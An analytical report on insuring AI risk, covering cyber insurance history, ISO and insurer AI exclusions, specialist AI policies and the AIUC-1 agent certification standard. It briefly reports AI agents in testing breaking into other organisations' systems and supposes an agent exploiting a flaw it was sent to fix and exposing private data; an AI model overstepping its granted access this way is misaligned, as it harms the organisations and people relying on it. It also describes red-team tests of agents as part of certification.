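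The threat of cancellation does little to prevent mistakes by a manager who misunderstands the question. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of a company that uses MFA but has forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) makes a similar point about questions on IT security spending, which many companies can't separate from the rest of their IT budget. Romanosky and colleagues found such a question on only one of 34 forms, but an honest company can easily get other questions wrong too.

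Travelers also discovered the gap only after the attack. Automated scanning makes it cheaper to check applicants beforehand. Trout says cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, sometimes with help from the cloud computing companies that host them. A scan that covered the manufacturer's servers could have revealed the problem in time to fix it.

### Why Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same from AI insurance

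Schwarcz and Wolff conclude from this history that insurers will do little to make AI safer, because they will set premiums by revenue and industry, as most cyber insurers did. Judging a company's security properly takes technical experts and a lot of time, and insurers that ask for too much annoy brokers and lose customers to rivals that ask for less. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder to assess, because an AI audit needs skills that most insurers lack. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm Accenture, only 20% of companies were themselves confident that they could secure their generative AI models.

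This account of pricing is somewhat too strong for the policies in the state filings, where more than half of the formulas gave some weight to security. But an insurer that rewards a company for answering yes to a security question on a form is not really rewarding security, so the conclusion about incentives mostly holds.

Their most worrying evidence is about what happens after an attack. Insurers often provide the lawyers who manage the response. Those lawyers sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were missing, because people harmed by the attack could use the record in court. Insurers' claims files can therefore lack the information needed to learn which safeguards work. Trout, who is much more optimistic about insurance, agrees that this happens and adds that lawyers sometimes prevent investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked.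 In these cases insurance can make companies less secure by keeping them from learning from their mistakes.

Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require AI companies to report harms and to test and audit their systems, rather than wait for insurers. Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022, twenty years after California's breach law. Schwarcz and Wolff blame the delay on officials who assumed that insurers would collect the data. They admit that regulators will also struggle to decide which AI safeguards to require. The cyber record supports their case for compulsory reporting better than their case for compulsory safeguards, because breach laws gave insurers data they couldn't get any other way.

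### Was verification the missing part?

Trout's reply begins with insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums they pay out in claims. A typical target is 40% to 60%. Trout points out that the 2017 NotPetya attack, which caused about $3 billion in insured losses, barely affected cyber insurers, whose loss ratio that year was 32.4%. Trout attributes the bad years of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, when staff suddenly began working from home on poorly protected systems. Loss ratios later returned to their earlier levels. On this view, insurers priced cyber risk well overall, even if they priced individual customers badly.

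NotPetya is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the loss fell on insurance other than cyber insurance. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion, mainly under property policies that its insurers argued were never meant to cover such an attack. The pandemic explanation also fits the dates poorly if ransomware claims were already jumping in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say. Even if Trout is right about both, an insurer can profit from careless customers if it charges them enough.

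CSIS says that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed an independent way to verify what customers said about their security, so insurers could price risk but not reduce it. For AI, CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to inspect companies' systems, and that a federal agency collect incident reports. Elsewhere in the paper, CSIS says that insurers' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice. The two views are hard to reconcile, because requirements that nobody checks can easily change only what companies write on their forms.

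Trout and colleagues put more weight on shared data. Cyber insurers kept their claims data to themselves because an insurer that knows more than its rivals can make more money. Large insurers did not form CyberAcuView, a joint organisation to analyse their combined data, until 2021. Trout and colleagues describe a project in which American anaesthetists and their malpractice insurers pooled confidential claims, studied what had gone wrong, and developed safer practices. Anaesthetists who adopted them got premium discounts of 15% to 25%. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Equipment also improved in those years, so the project doesn't explain the whole drop, but cyber insurers could have learned the value of automated hardening much sooner from a similar project.

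Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, call the cyber insurance market "thriving" and expect AI cover to grow in the same way. But growth is not evidence that insured companies become more careful. Even the growth impresses Trout and colleagues less, because insurance pays for only 28% of an insured company's losses in the average breach. A company that bears most of the loss itself still has a good reason to prevent it, so moral hazard in this market may be fairly mild.

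### How far AI resembles cyber risk

AI insurers face almost the same concentration risk as cyber insurers. Companies in every industry depend on Windows or Amazon's cloud, so a single flaw can hit a large share of a cyber insurer's customers at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. Cyber insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sold and excluding events such as state-sponsored attacks, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same.

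AI changes at least as fast as cyber risk, so an insurer's claims from two years ago may involve systems that nobody uses any more. Trout and colleagues see this as a reason for cooperating, because insurers gain less by guarding data that will be out of date in months.

Cyber incidents are almost always deliberate, and criminals adapt when their victims improve their defences. Many AI failures are accidents, such as a chatbot quoting the wrong price, so fixes for them may last longer, although people also attack AI systems deliberately. Schwarcz and Wolff accept this difference but think rapid change in AI will still make most losses hard to predict. They make an exception for visible and frequent harms, such as self-driving car crashes, which they think insurers could model reliably.

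The two sides disagree most about how easy it is to inspect an AI system. Trout argues that insurers can cheaply red-team a live system, meaning attack it to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear power plant. Trout and colleagues cite researchers who tried to extract copyrighted text from similarly capable models from different companies and got very different results. At least for copyright claims, insurers can use a test to tell good risks from bad ones. Schwarcz and Wolff are right that insurers would need experts to run such tests. It may be harder to know which test results predict claims, which insurers can learn only by comparing the results with customers' later losses.

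Trout and colleagues also expect companies to share AI incident data more willingly than cyber incident data. A record of how often a chatbot gives false answers doesn't help hackers or reveal anyone's personal information. But companies hit by cyberattacks kept quiet partly because they feared lawsuits, and a chatbot's error record could help a customer prove that a company knew it was unreliable. Unless the law protects companies that report incidents or requires them to report, they could withhold this data from AI insurers too.

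Insurers cover most cyber risk through separate cyber policies, which lets their underwriters specialise, but they cover AI losses through many kinds of policy, including general liability, professional liability and cyber. Schwarcz and Wolff think this will make it harder for any insurer to develop expertise in AI. It would become easier if insurers removed AI from their ordinary policies and sold cover for it separately, as they did with cyber.

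## Why are insurers excluding AI from ordinary business policies?

Insurers have started to remove AI from their ordinary business policies. Until recently, most of those policies did not mention AI, so if a chatbot's mistake led to an injury and the policy covered injuries, the insurer had to pay. Lawyers call this unstated cover "silent AI". It suits customers but worries insurers, who have taken on a risk without asking about it or charging for it. Twenty years ago, insurers discovered that they were covering hacking losses in the same way, which is known as "silent cyber". They responded by removing cyber risk from ordinary policies, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, says they are now doing the same with AI.

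### What the new clauses remove

Many American insurers build their policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a law firm's estimate that about 82% of American property and liability policies are based on ISO's forms. In January 2026, ISO introduced optional endorsements that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures people, damages their property or harms their reputation.

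Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, written for independent insurance agents, describes the three main forms. CG 40 47, the broadest, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation and invasion of privacy) when the harm arises out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 amends the separate cover for harm caused by a firm's products or finished work, and removes bodily injury and property damage.

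ISO defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create "content or responses", such as text, images or code. The word "responses" could be read very broadly. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted camera system that passes thousands of faulty products on a production line. An insurer could argue that each "pass" was a response, although few engineers would call the system generative AI.

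The phrase "arising out of" may matter even more. Suppose a roofer asks a chatbot how much weight a roof can bear, does the rest of the job without AI, and the roof later collapses. The exclusion could apply even though AI did only a small part of the work, according to an insurance researcher quoted in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Checking the chatbot's answer might not protect the roofer's coverage. The insurance broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that an insurer may refuse a claim over an AI-assisted drawing even if the project's staff reviewed and approved it. Courts have not yet settled how broadly the wording applies.

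W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has written a much wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors, managers of benefit plans, and firms accused of giving bad advice or service. It removes cover for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, generative or not. CSIS points out that the word "alleged" lets the insurer refuse a claim because of what the other side says. If a client sued a surveyor and wrongly claimed that a chatbot had written the report, the surveyor could lose cover even though nobody had used one. The law firm Lathrop GPM finds that such exclusions can also remove cover for claims that a company's AI governance was inadequate, or that the company failed to notice AI-generated content from someone else.

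### Permission to exclude and actual exclusion

The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

Regulators approved only about 41% of filings between January and late April, according to data from Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurance filings, in Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026). They had rejected fewer than 1%, so most of the rest were probably awaiting a decision. Regulators objected to vague definitions, overly broad wording, conflicts with new state AI laws, and clauses that released the insurer from its duty to defend the customer in court.

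The largest count, by the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, found 4,078 state records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, Rosanes reports. The records are of filings, not policies, and an insurer that files the same clause in many states may appear many times.

These figures don't measure how many businesses have lost cover. Insurers often file a clause to have it ready, then attach it only to the policies of customers who look risky. AIG, one of the largest American insurers, asked for an AI exclusion and has said it has no current plans to use it. Joe Lam, who helped write ISO's endorsements at Verisk, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to a Claims Journal article that Carrier Management republished. Nobody appears to have published the share of issued policies that include an AI exclusion.

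The co-founder of Testudo, which sells insurance for generative AI and so may benefit from the exclusions, expected 95% of insurers to use them immediately. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, also expects rapid adoption, but told Claims Journal that insurers have reasons to hesitate. A policy with a broad AI exclusion is harder to sell, and some insurers may prefer to cover the risk for a higher premium.

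CSIS also illustrates the retreat with a chart from the Geneva Association, an international body of insurance chief executives, but the chart is weak evidence. It compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of policy and shows no cover in about 80% of the combinations. The chart adapts a 2023 analysis by the insurance broker Aon, which predates ISO's exclusions, and many of the gaps have little to do with AI. An employment policy, for example, wouldn't pay for a product recall whatever the cause.

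### Nine tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine tests for whether private insurers can cover a risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, applies them to generative AI, which fails the three marked in bold in the table.

| Test | What an insurer wants | Problem with generative AI |
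|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic checks, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
| **Maximum possible loss** | The insurer can afford the worst event | Bad AI-written code could disrupt many firms |
| **Average loss** | A typical claim is moderate | Fines and damage to reputation could be large |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar claims to learn from | Little history so far, though claims should accumulate |
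| **Information asymmetry** | The insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage AI |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers claims and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Acceptable limits | Customers can buy enough cover | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | AI can produce harmful or biased content |
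| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is clear | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that these judgments are subjective. They also conclude that older kinds of AI, which classify things or make predictions from data, pass the tests relatively well. If they are right, their analysis gives some support to ISO's exclusions but much less to Berkley's exclusion, which covers every kind of AI.

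CSIS illustrates average loss with examples ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada owed after its chatbot misinformed a customer, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It presents these as results of the same failure, an AI system confidently producing false content, but that doesn't describe the copyright settlement or another of its examples, in which criminals used a fake video call to steal $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. Insurers would find these risks easier to price separately than as a single "AI" risk.

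The rise in lawsuits has also alarmed insurers. Testudo counted a 978% increase in American lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025. The percentage is high partly because there were few cases in 2021. About 12% of the lawsuits are about patents, which ordinary general liability policies don't cover.

Insurers could reduce the information asymmetry between themselves and their customers. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 people in that market. Most answers rested on opinion, because insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI when they sold policies. The history of cyber insurance shows that insurers can't learn everything from a questionnaire, but many had not yet asked the basic questions about AI.

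### When one failure hits every customer

Maximum possible loss is the hardest of the three failed tests to fix, because many companies rely on the same few AI models.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance every year of an AI accident that costs $1 million. The insurer should expect about ten accidents a year, costing $10 million in total. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer would have more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500, so $20 million would almost always be enough to pay for them.

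Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, and the only risk is a 1% chance each year that it fails for all of them at once. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other. If it charged $10 million a year, it would need a century of premiums to pay for that one event. Selling more policies makes losses from unrelated accidents more predictable, but here it only increases the loss when the model fails.

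The real risk comes from both firms' own mistakes and the model they share. If each source accounted for half of a firm's 1% annual chance of a loss, the insurer would typically pay about $5 million a year but would still face a $1 billion loss about once in 200 years.

Kevin Kalinich, an executive at Aon, has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's AI agent, but not a failure that produced a thousand losses at once. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* reports that the insurer Chubb has agreed to cover some AI incidents but not "widespread" ones that could affect many customers simultaneously. Correlated loss is a good reason for Chubb's exclusion, but it does not on its own explain ISO's CG 40 47, which also removes cover for the roofer whose chatbot made one mistake on one roof.

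### AI agents and the word "user"

AI agents create further problems because they can operate software, open company files and move money with little supervision. In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for them. Many agents run on generative AI, so CG 40 47 may already apply to them. A separate clause could settle whether it applies to harm caused by an agent's actions, such as deleting a database, rather than by anything it wrote.

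Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, explains in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that the risk from agents is hard to price because they behave unpredictably and leave few records of what they did and why. In mid-2026 several developers disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems, though apparently without causing serious damage.

Cyber policies usually pay after a security event, such as a break-in by a hacker or an employee stealing data. An AI agent can cause a loss without either. For example, a company might give an agent network access to fix security flaws, and the agent might exploit one and expose private data. No outsider has attacked the company, and the agent may have used only the access it was given.

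Coverage under some policies also depends on what a "user" does. After the incidents, guidance written with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check how their cyber and technology policies define the word. If the definition covers only employees and contractors, the insurer may be able to refuse a claim over an agent's actions. Including agents in the definition would remove that reason for refusal, but it wouldn't settle who should ultimately pay. The company using the agent may blame the developer, which may reply that the customer gave the agent too much access.

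In their July 2026 report for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout and colleagues describe insurers' exposure to AI agents as largely unpriced. They estimate that more than 90% of it sits in silent cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI, mostly cyber, directors', general liability and technology policies (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). The company sells an alternative, and some people in the industry regard such warnings as overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. But if the figure is even roughly right, insurers had excluded very little of this risk by mid-2026.

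### Cyber insurers are mostly keeping AI

Cyber insurers, by contrast, are mostly clarifying how their policies apply to AI and seldom excluding it, Reuters found in August 2026 after speaking to analysts and eight executives at major companies (Claims Journal, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, 2026). The insurer QBE said its cyber policy still covers the loss if AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions, for failures that hit many customers at once and for costly decisions by agents that are working as designed.

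Cyber insurers probably have an easier choice about covering AI than general liability insurers do. Customers buy cyber policies for protection against digital attacks, and a policy that excluded attacks using AI would soon be worth little. Cyber insurers also already ask about customers' computer systems. General liability insurers sell to restaurants and roofers as well as software firms, and according to the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, these insurers don't currently assess or price AI risks.

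A cyber policy doesn't replace the cover that ISO's clauses remove, because it is mainly for digital losses, not physical damage such as a collapsed roof. The law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that a company could hold several policies, each with a different AI restriction, and find that none covers a particular claim. Some specialist insurers now sell AI cover, but Trades Coverage found no state-approved policy that restores the cover contractors lose through the exclusions.

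### Do exclusions make firms more careful?

An exclusion removes moral hazard, which could make a firm more careful if it can afford to pay for its own mistakes. If the firm has too little money to pay a judgment, the main effect may be that its victims receive less compensation.

An exclusion also gives a firm no guidance on which precautions work and no reward for taking them. If Gallagher's reading is right, an engineer who checks every AI-assisted drawing loses the same cover as one who checks none. The wording also weakens the incentive to limit AI use. If a single AI estimate is enough to lose cover for a whole job, a contractor who has used AI for an estimate loses no more cover by using it for the structural calculations too. The only sure way to keep cover is to avoid AI entirely, although some firms may find it easier to stop keeping records of their AI use.

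Insuraviews expects some insurers to adopt blanket exclusions and others to keep covering AI use that the customer discloses and an auditor can check. The second approach would be more useful because it would give customers a reason to keep good records.

CSIS expects exclusions to slow the adoption of AI, but no published study appears to have tested whether firms changed their use of it after losing cover. Contractors' use of AI was still growing as the exclusions arrived. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 industry leaders by the software company ServiceTitan, 38% of contractors said AI had a measurable effect on their business, up from 17% a year earlier. The survey doesn't rule out that exclusions slow adoption, since few contractors may have had one by then and adoption might otherwise have grown faster.

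An exclusion can't change the behaviour of a firm that doesn't know about it. When Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in early 2025, more than 60% of respondents from medium and large firms believed that their existing policies covered generative AI. Many may have been right at the time, because a policy that doesn't mention AI can still cover it, which is known as "silent AI". Fenwick warns that insurers sometimes narrow cover through small changes to definitions, which a customer may not notice until it makes a claim.

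Customers who require suppliers to carry insurance may not notice the exclusions either. Gallagher says that many public agencies still assume a standard general liability policy broadly covers injuries and property damage. A contractor whose policy excludes AI can therefore appear to meet an agency's insurance requirement, win the contract, and use AI on the job without cover for it.

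## What must a company do to buy insurance for its AI?

A company that does not want to rely on silent AI cover can buy affirmative AI cover, which explicitly insures specified AI losses. Only a few specialists sell it, and most of them want to examine the AI first. Some insurers review a customer's systems and governance in a process "akin to a technical audit", according to the Geneva Association (2025). The main products differ in what triggers a payout.

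| Seller | What the policy pays for | Reported limit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure, sold through Mosaic | Losses when an AI system performs worse than an agreed level | €15 million |
| Armilla | Claims over AI errors, including made-up answers | $25 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | $9.25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Losses caused by AI agents | $50 million |

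The Testudo figure comes from an insurance website, AgentInsured (2026), not from the company. Insurers' public descriptions may also overstate what their policies cover. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They counted a product as covering a threat if the insurer's public description named that threat, and they warn that a test based on actual policy wording would find much less cover.

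### Cover for poor performance

Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, launched its AI insurance, aiSure, at the end of 2018 and at first "found few takers" (Banham 2022, *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*). Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three forms of cover. An AI vendor can insure the performance guarantee it gives its customers, a company can insure its own losses from AI it uses, and either can insure against lawsuits, for example over discrimination.

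A performance policy pays when an error rate crosses the agreed threshold, whatever the reason, as Michael Berger of Munich Re explained in Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger*. No one has to sue or prove carelessness. The threshold varies by customer. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, gave three examples: valuing a property within 10% of its sale price, detecting 95% of defects on a production line, and catching 98% of fraudulent transactions. Outages, data breaches and negligent deployment still fall under a company's other policies, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*.

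Before offering cover, Munich Re looks at how the customer built the model, including whether the training data were representative, and how the customer monitors and updates it. It then uses the model's past results to estimate how often the model will miss the threshold, and the premium depends on that estimate. Berger told Computer Weekly that this assessment requires cooperation and openness from the customer. Mosaic also requires historical data comparing the model's predictions with what happened, so a company that has never checked its AI against real outcomes must do so before it can buy the policy.

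Generative AI is harder to insure this way because many questions have no single correct answer. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* says the parties should test the system on one specified task, restrict the topics users can ask about, and define in advance what counts as false information. Many products also run on a model from another company, which can change it without explaining how. If that model gets significantly worse, Munich Re may pause the cover, change the threshold or adjust the fee. Pausing protects the insurer from having to pay every customer of the same model at once, but it leaves those customers uninsured when they are most likely to have losses.

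### A worked example

Suppose a vendor sells a shop a program that blocks fraudulent card payments, and guarantees that it will catch 98% of them. The 98% comes from Bertram, and the other numbers in this example are invented. The shop handles 1 million payments a year, 10,000 of them are fraudulent, and each fraud the program misses costs the shop $500. The policy pays for any misses beyond the 2% the guarantee allows.

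In the first year the program catches 9,600 frauds, or 96%. It misses 400, which is 200 more than the guarantee allows, so the insurer pays 200 × $500 = $100,000. The shop bears the cost of the other 200 misses.

The vendor could avoid a payout the next year by making the program block payments more readily. The table compares this stricter setting with the current one and with a useless program that approves everything.

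| Setting | Fraud caught | Genuine payments blocked | Share of all decisions that are correct | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 96% | 5,000 | 99.46% | $100,000 |
| Stricter | 98% | 30,000 | 96.98% | None |
| Approve everything | 0% | 0 | 99.00% | $4.9 million |

The stricter setting meets the guarantee and may lower the vendor's premium. But if each blocked sale costs the shop $10 in profit, the shop loses another $250,000 a year. It gains nothing in return, because the insurer was already paying for the 200 extra frauds that the program now catches.

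Guaranteeing the share of correct decisions would be worse. A program that approves every payment would meet a 99% guarantee, because 99% of payments are genuine. The vendor has a reason to build a better program only if the guarantee sets separate limits on missed fraud and blocked genuine sales.

Even with a good metric, once the program reaches the threshold, the policy gives the vendor no reason to improve it further, for example from 98% to 99%, except for a possible discount at renewal. Averages and tolerances can also hide mistakes that fall on one group. A valuation model could undervalue every home in one district by 9% and still meet a tolerance of 10% of the sale price. Munich Re's answer is to agree on a separate measure of fairness, though it warns that the owner of a model that passes such a test can still lose a discrimination lawsuit.

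Munich Re has also used human performance as the benchmark. In an example on its page for *aiSelf*, a bank replaces its property valuers with its own AI models, and the insurer pays when the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. This is a sensible standard for a bank deciding whether to automate, but someone has to judge whether a human would have made the same mistake.

### Cover for errors and lawsuits

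Armilla, a Canadian company that sells insurance on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, began with a narrower product, a warranty that refunded customers if an AI model they had bought did not perform as Armilla's assessment said it would. One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty* (2024), a sample term sheet, put the premium at 3% to 5% of the model's subscription cost, the assessment at $10,000 to $20,000, and the maximum refund at one year's subscription. On a $200,000 subscription, the premium would be $6,000 to $10,000, so the assessment could cost more than the warranty, although several customers buying the same model would not each have to pay for an assessment.

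The warranty did not apply if the customer used the model on data unlike the test data or for a different purpose, or if the failure came from a cyberattack. It also excluded failures caused by the vendor changing the model in a way that altered its tested performance. That exclusion gives vendors a good reason to have updates retested, but it could also make them slower to release fixes.

Armilla's liability policy, launched in April 2025, pays for legal claims by other people. It covers losses from false or inaccurate answers, wrong decisions by AI agents, private data leaked in an AI's answers, property damage, and some fines under AI laws (Armilla AI, 2026). Each policy comes with an evaluation of the customer's system. A package with the insurer Chaucer adds $10 million of cyber cover and sets in advance which policy pays when a loss involves both AI and a cyber incident, according to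 Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. This could prevent some of the gaps between policies that lawyers have warned about.

Armilla will not cover medical diagnosis or mental health tools, according to AgentInsured's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model*. If so, a company that makes such a tool could not use an Armilla policy to show that the tool is safe, however good it is.

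Testudo launched its policy in January 2026 for medium and large companies that use generative AI. CSIS describes it as a claims-made policy that covers litigation. Like the employers' insurance that Talesh studied, it may lead more to advice on avoiding lawsuits than to better AI.

Established insurers mostly add AI to policies they already sell. CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026. Beazley's underwriters require companies to answer a set of questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. If nobody checks the answers, they will have the same weakness as those on cyber insurance forms.

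AXA XL has offered an AI endorsement to its cyber policy since October 2024. It covers tampering with training data, infringement of usage rights, and violations of the EU's AI Act. But it covers only companies that develop or run their own generative AI models, not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. According to CSIS, this is because a company that controls its model is much easier to check. Most companies don't control the models they use, so the endorsement leaves out many that might want it.

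### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, Fortune (2025) reported. Its standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements in six areas. AIUC reproduced the July 2026 version in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

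| Area | Requirements | Example about the system's behaviour | Example about documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data out of another's answers | A policy on how the company uses customer data |
| Security | 10 | Resist attempts to manipulate the agent | Rules on publishing technical details |
| Safety | 12 | Avoid harmful or off-topic answers | A graded list of risks |
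| Reliability | 4 | Avoid made-up answers and unauthorised actions | Records of test results |
| Accountability | 15 | Tell users that they are dealing with an AI | Plans for what to do when the AI fails |
| Society | 2 | Block help with cyberattacks (supplementary) | The model developer's own test results |

Six of the requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. The tests cover manipulation by attackers, harmful answers, off-topic answers, unauthorised actions, made-up answers, and any other high-risk outputs the company has identified. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue a refund without permission. The company must show that it has restricted which tools the agent can use and limited the size or number of its transactions. A tester then tries to make the agent break those limits.

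AIUC runs these tests itself. Audit firms it has accredited check the company's documents and controls, and AIUC reviews everything and issues the certificate. The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1* (2026) by Sigman, who works for Schellman, the first accredited auditor. The tests include more than 5,000 scenarios, but many are variations on the same attack, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. A certificate lasts 12 months. Mindgard found no published rule on what happens to a company that fails a quarterly test.

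The written requirements include tests, records and fixes, but they set no limit on the number of failures either.

Some requirements have titles about the AI's behaviour but can be met mostly with documents. For "Prevent IP violations", the core control is a record of the protections that the model's developer offers, and filtering the agent's answers for copyrighted material is supplementary. For "Prevent catastrophic misuse", which covers help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the core control is the developer's test results. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model could meet both requirements without changing the agent.

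Several of the strongest safeguards are voluntary. AIUC makes it optional to flag high-risk answers for human review and to let users stop or redirect the agent. Human approval before sensitive actions is a supplementary control. These choices may make sense for a customer service chatbot, but they mean that a certificate alone doesn't show that a person can intervene.

The security specialist Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the company also decides which of its agents to submit. Buyers should ask which tools, data and model versions the audit covered, and ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificate doesn't show that a bank has set up the system safely.

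### Has anyone made their AI safer to get cover?

There appears to be no published case of a company getting insurance or a lower price because it changed its AI. Firms that sell these services make only general claims. Armilla says its underwriting "rewards prevention" through better terms and prices. Dawson and Wahl (2026) make that argument for the company in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, but they don't name a customer that benefited or give the size of any discount.

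Sigman's account comes closest to evidence. Sigman says that AIUC looks for gaps in a company's policies and technical safeguards and helps the company fix them before running its tests. Some agents probably become safer during those weeks. But Schellman earns money from the audits, and Sigman gives no example or before-and-after results.

A testimonial on Armilla AI's *AI Insurance* page shows another reason to buy. Joseph Zhou, co-founder of the software company Accend, needed an independent audit to bid for a contract with a large financial technology firm. Zhou praises Armilla for working quickly and offering a warranty, but does not mention any change to the system.

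AIUC tests the same agents every three months, so it could publish how often agents fail their first test and how often they fail later ones. Fewer failures on later tests would not prove that the agents had become safer overall, because companies may only have learned to pass the tests.

### When one firm sets the standard, tests and insures

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the agencies gave overly generous ratings. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because they lose money if the agents they certify and insure cause losses.

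An insurer can reasonably test its own customers when, like Munich Re, it examines a model and pays if its judgement was wrong. A conflict of interest arises when other people rely on the result. A company can get an AIUC-1 certificate and show it to buyers without ever buying AIUC's insurance. If the company's agent then causes harm, AIUC has collected its fee and loses only some of its reputation.

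The founders' argument is weaker even for insured agents. Mindgard reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. A partner insurer pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission that may depend partly on the size of those claims. Underwriters Laboratories had a stronger incentive to be strict in its early years, when the insurers that funded it also paid the fire claims.

AIUC acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in certification, and warns that relying on a few testing firms could create "correlated false confidence". The insurer that bears the losses could reduce this conflict of interest by hiring someone else to retest a sample of certified agents. Publishing the results would also help buyers who have no insurance relationship with AIUC.

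### Are the limits high enough?

Specialist insurers offer limits of $25 million to $50 million, which CSIS contrasts with lawsuits that already run into the billions. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was 30 times the largest of these limits. But Anthropic develops AI models, and most customers for these policies only use them. A $25 million limit would easily cover the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed for its chatbot's mistake. It would also cover the $365,000 that a tutoring company paid in 2023 to settle a case over discriminatory AI hiring decisions, an example that Munich Re uses to sell its own insurance.

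Copyright infringement could be expensive even for an ordinary user. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes. At that rate, damages for 167 works would exceed a $25 million limit, and damages for 334 would exceed $50 million.

A low limit also reduces the insurer's financial interest in safety. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of a $1.5 billion loss and a $50 million policy. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent an average of $7.5 million of harm a year but save the insurer only $250,000 a year, so it would have no reason to offer a bigger discount. If the company has too few assets to cover the rest of the loss, it and its insurer together may have too little at stake to pay for the safeguard.

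## Can insurance discipline the developers of the most powerful models?

A few companies, often called frontier developers, build the most powerful AI models, and businesses in almost every industry depend on these models. A developer's mistake could therefore cost far more than a mistake by a company that only uses AI, but developers have little insurance compared with the claims they face.

### Small policies and large bank balances

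In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, but all of the newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses. Kalinich of Aon told the newspaper that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that supply models.

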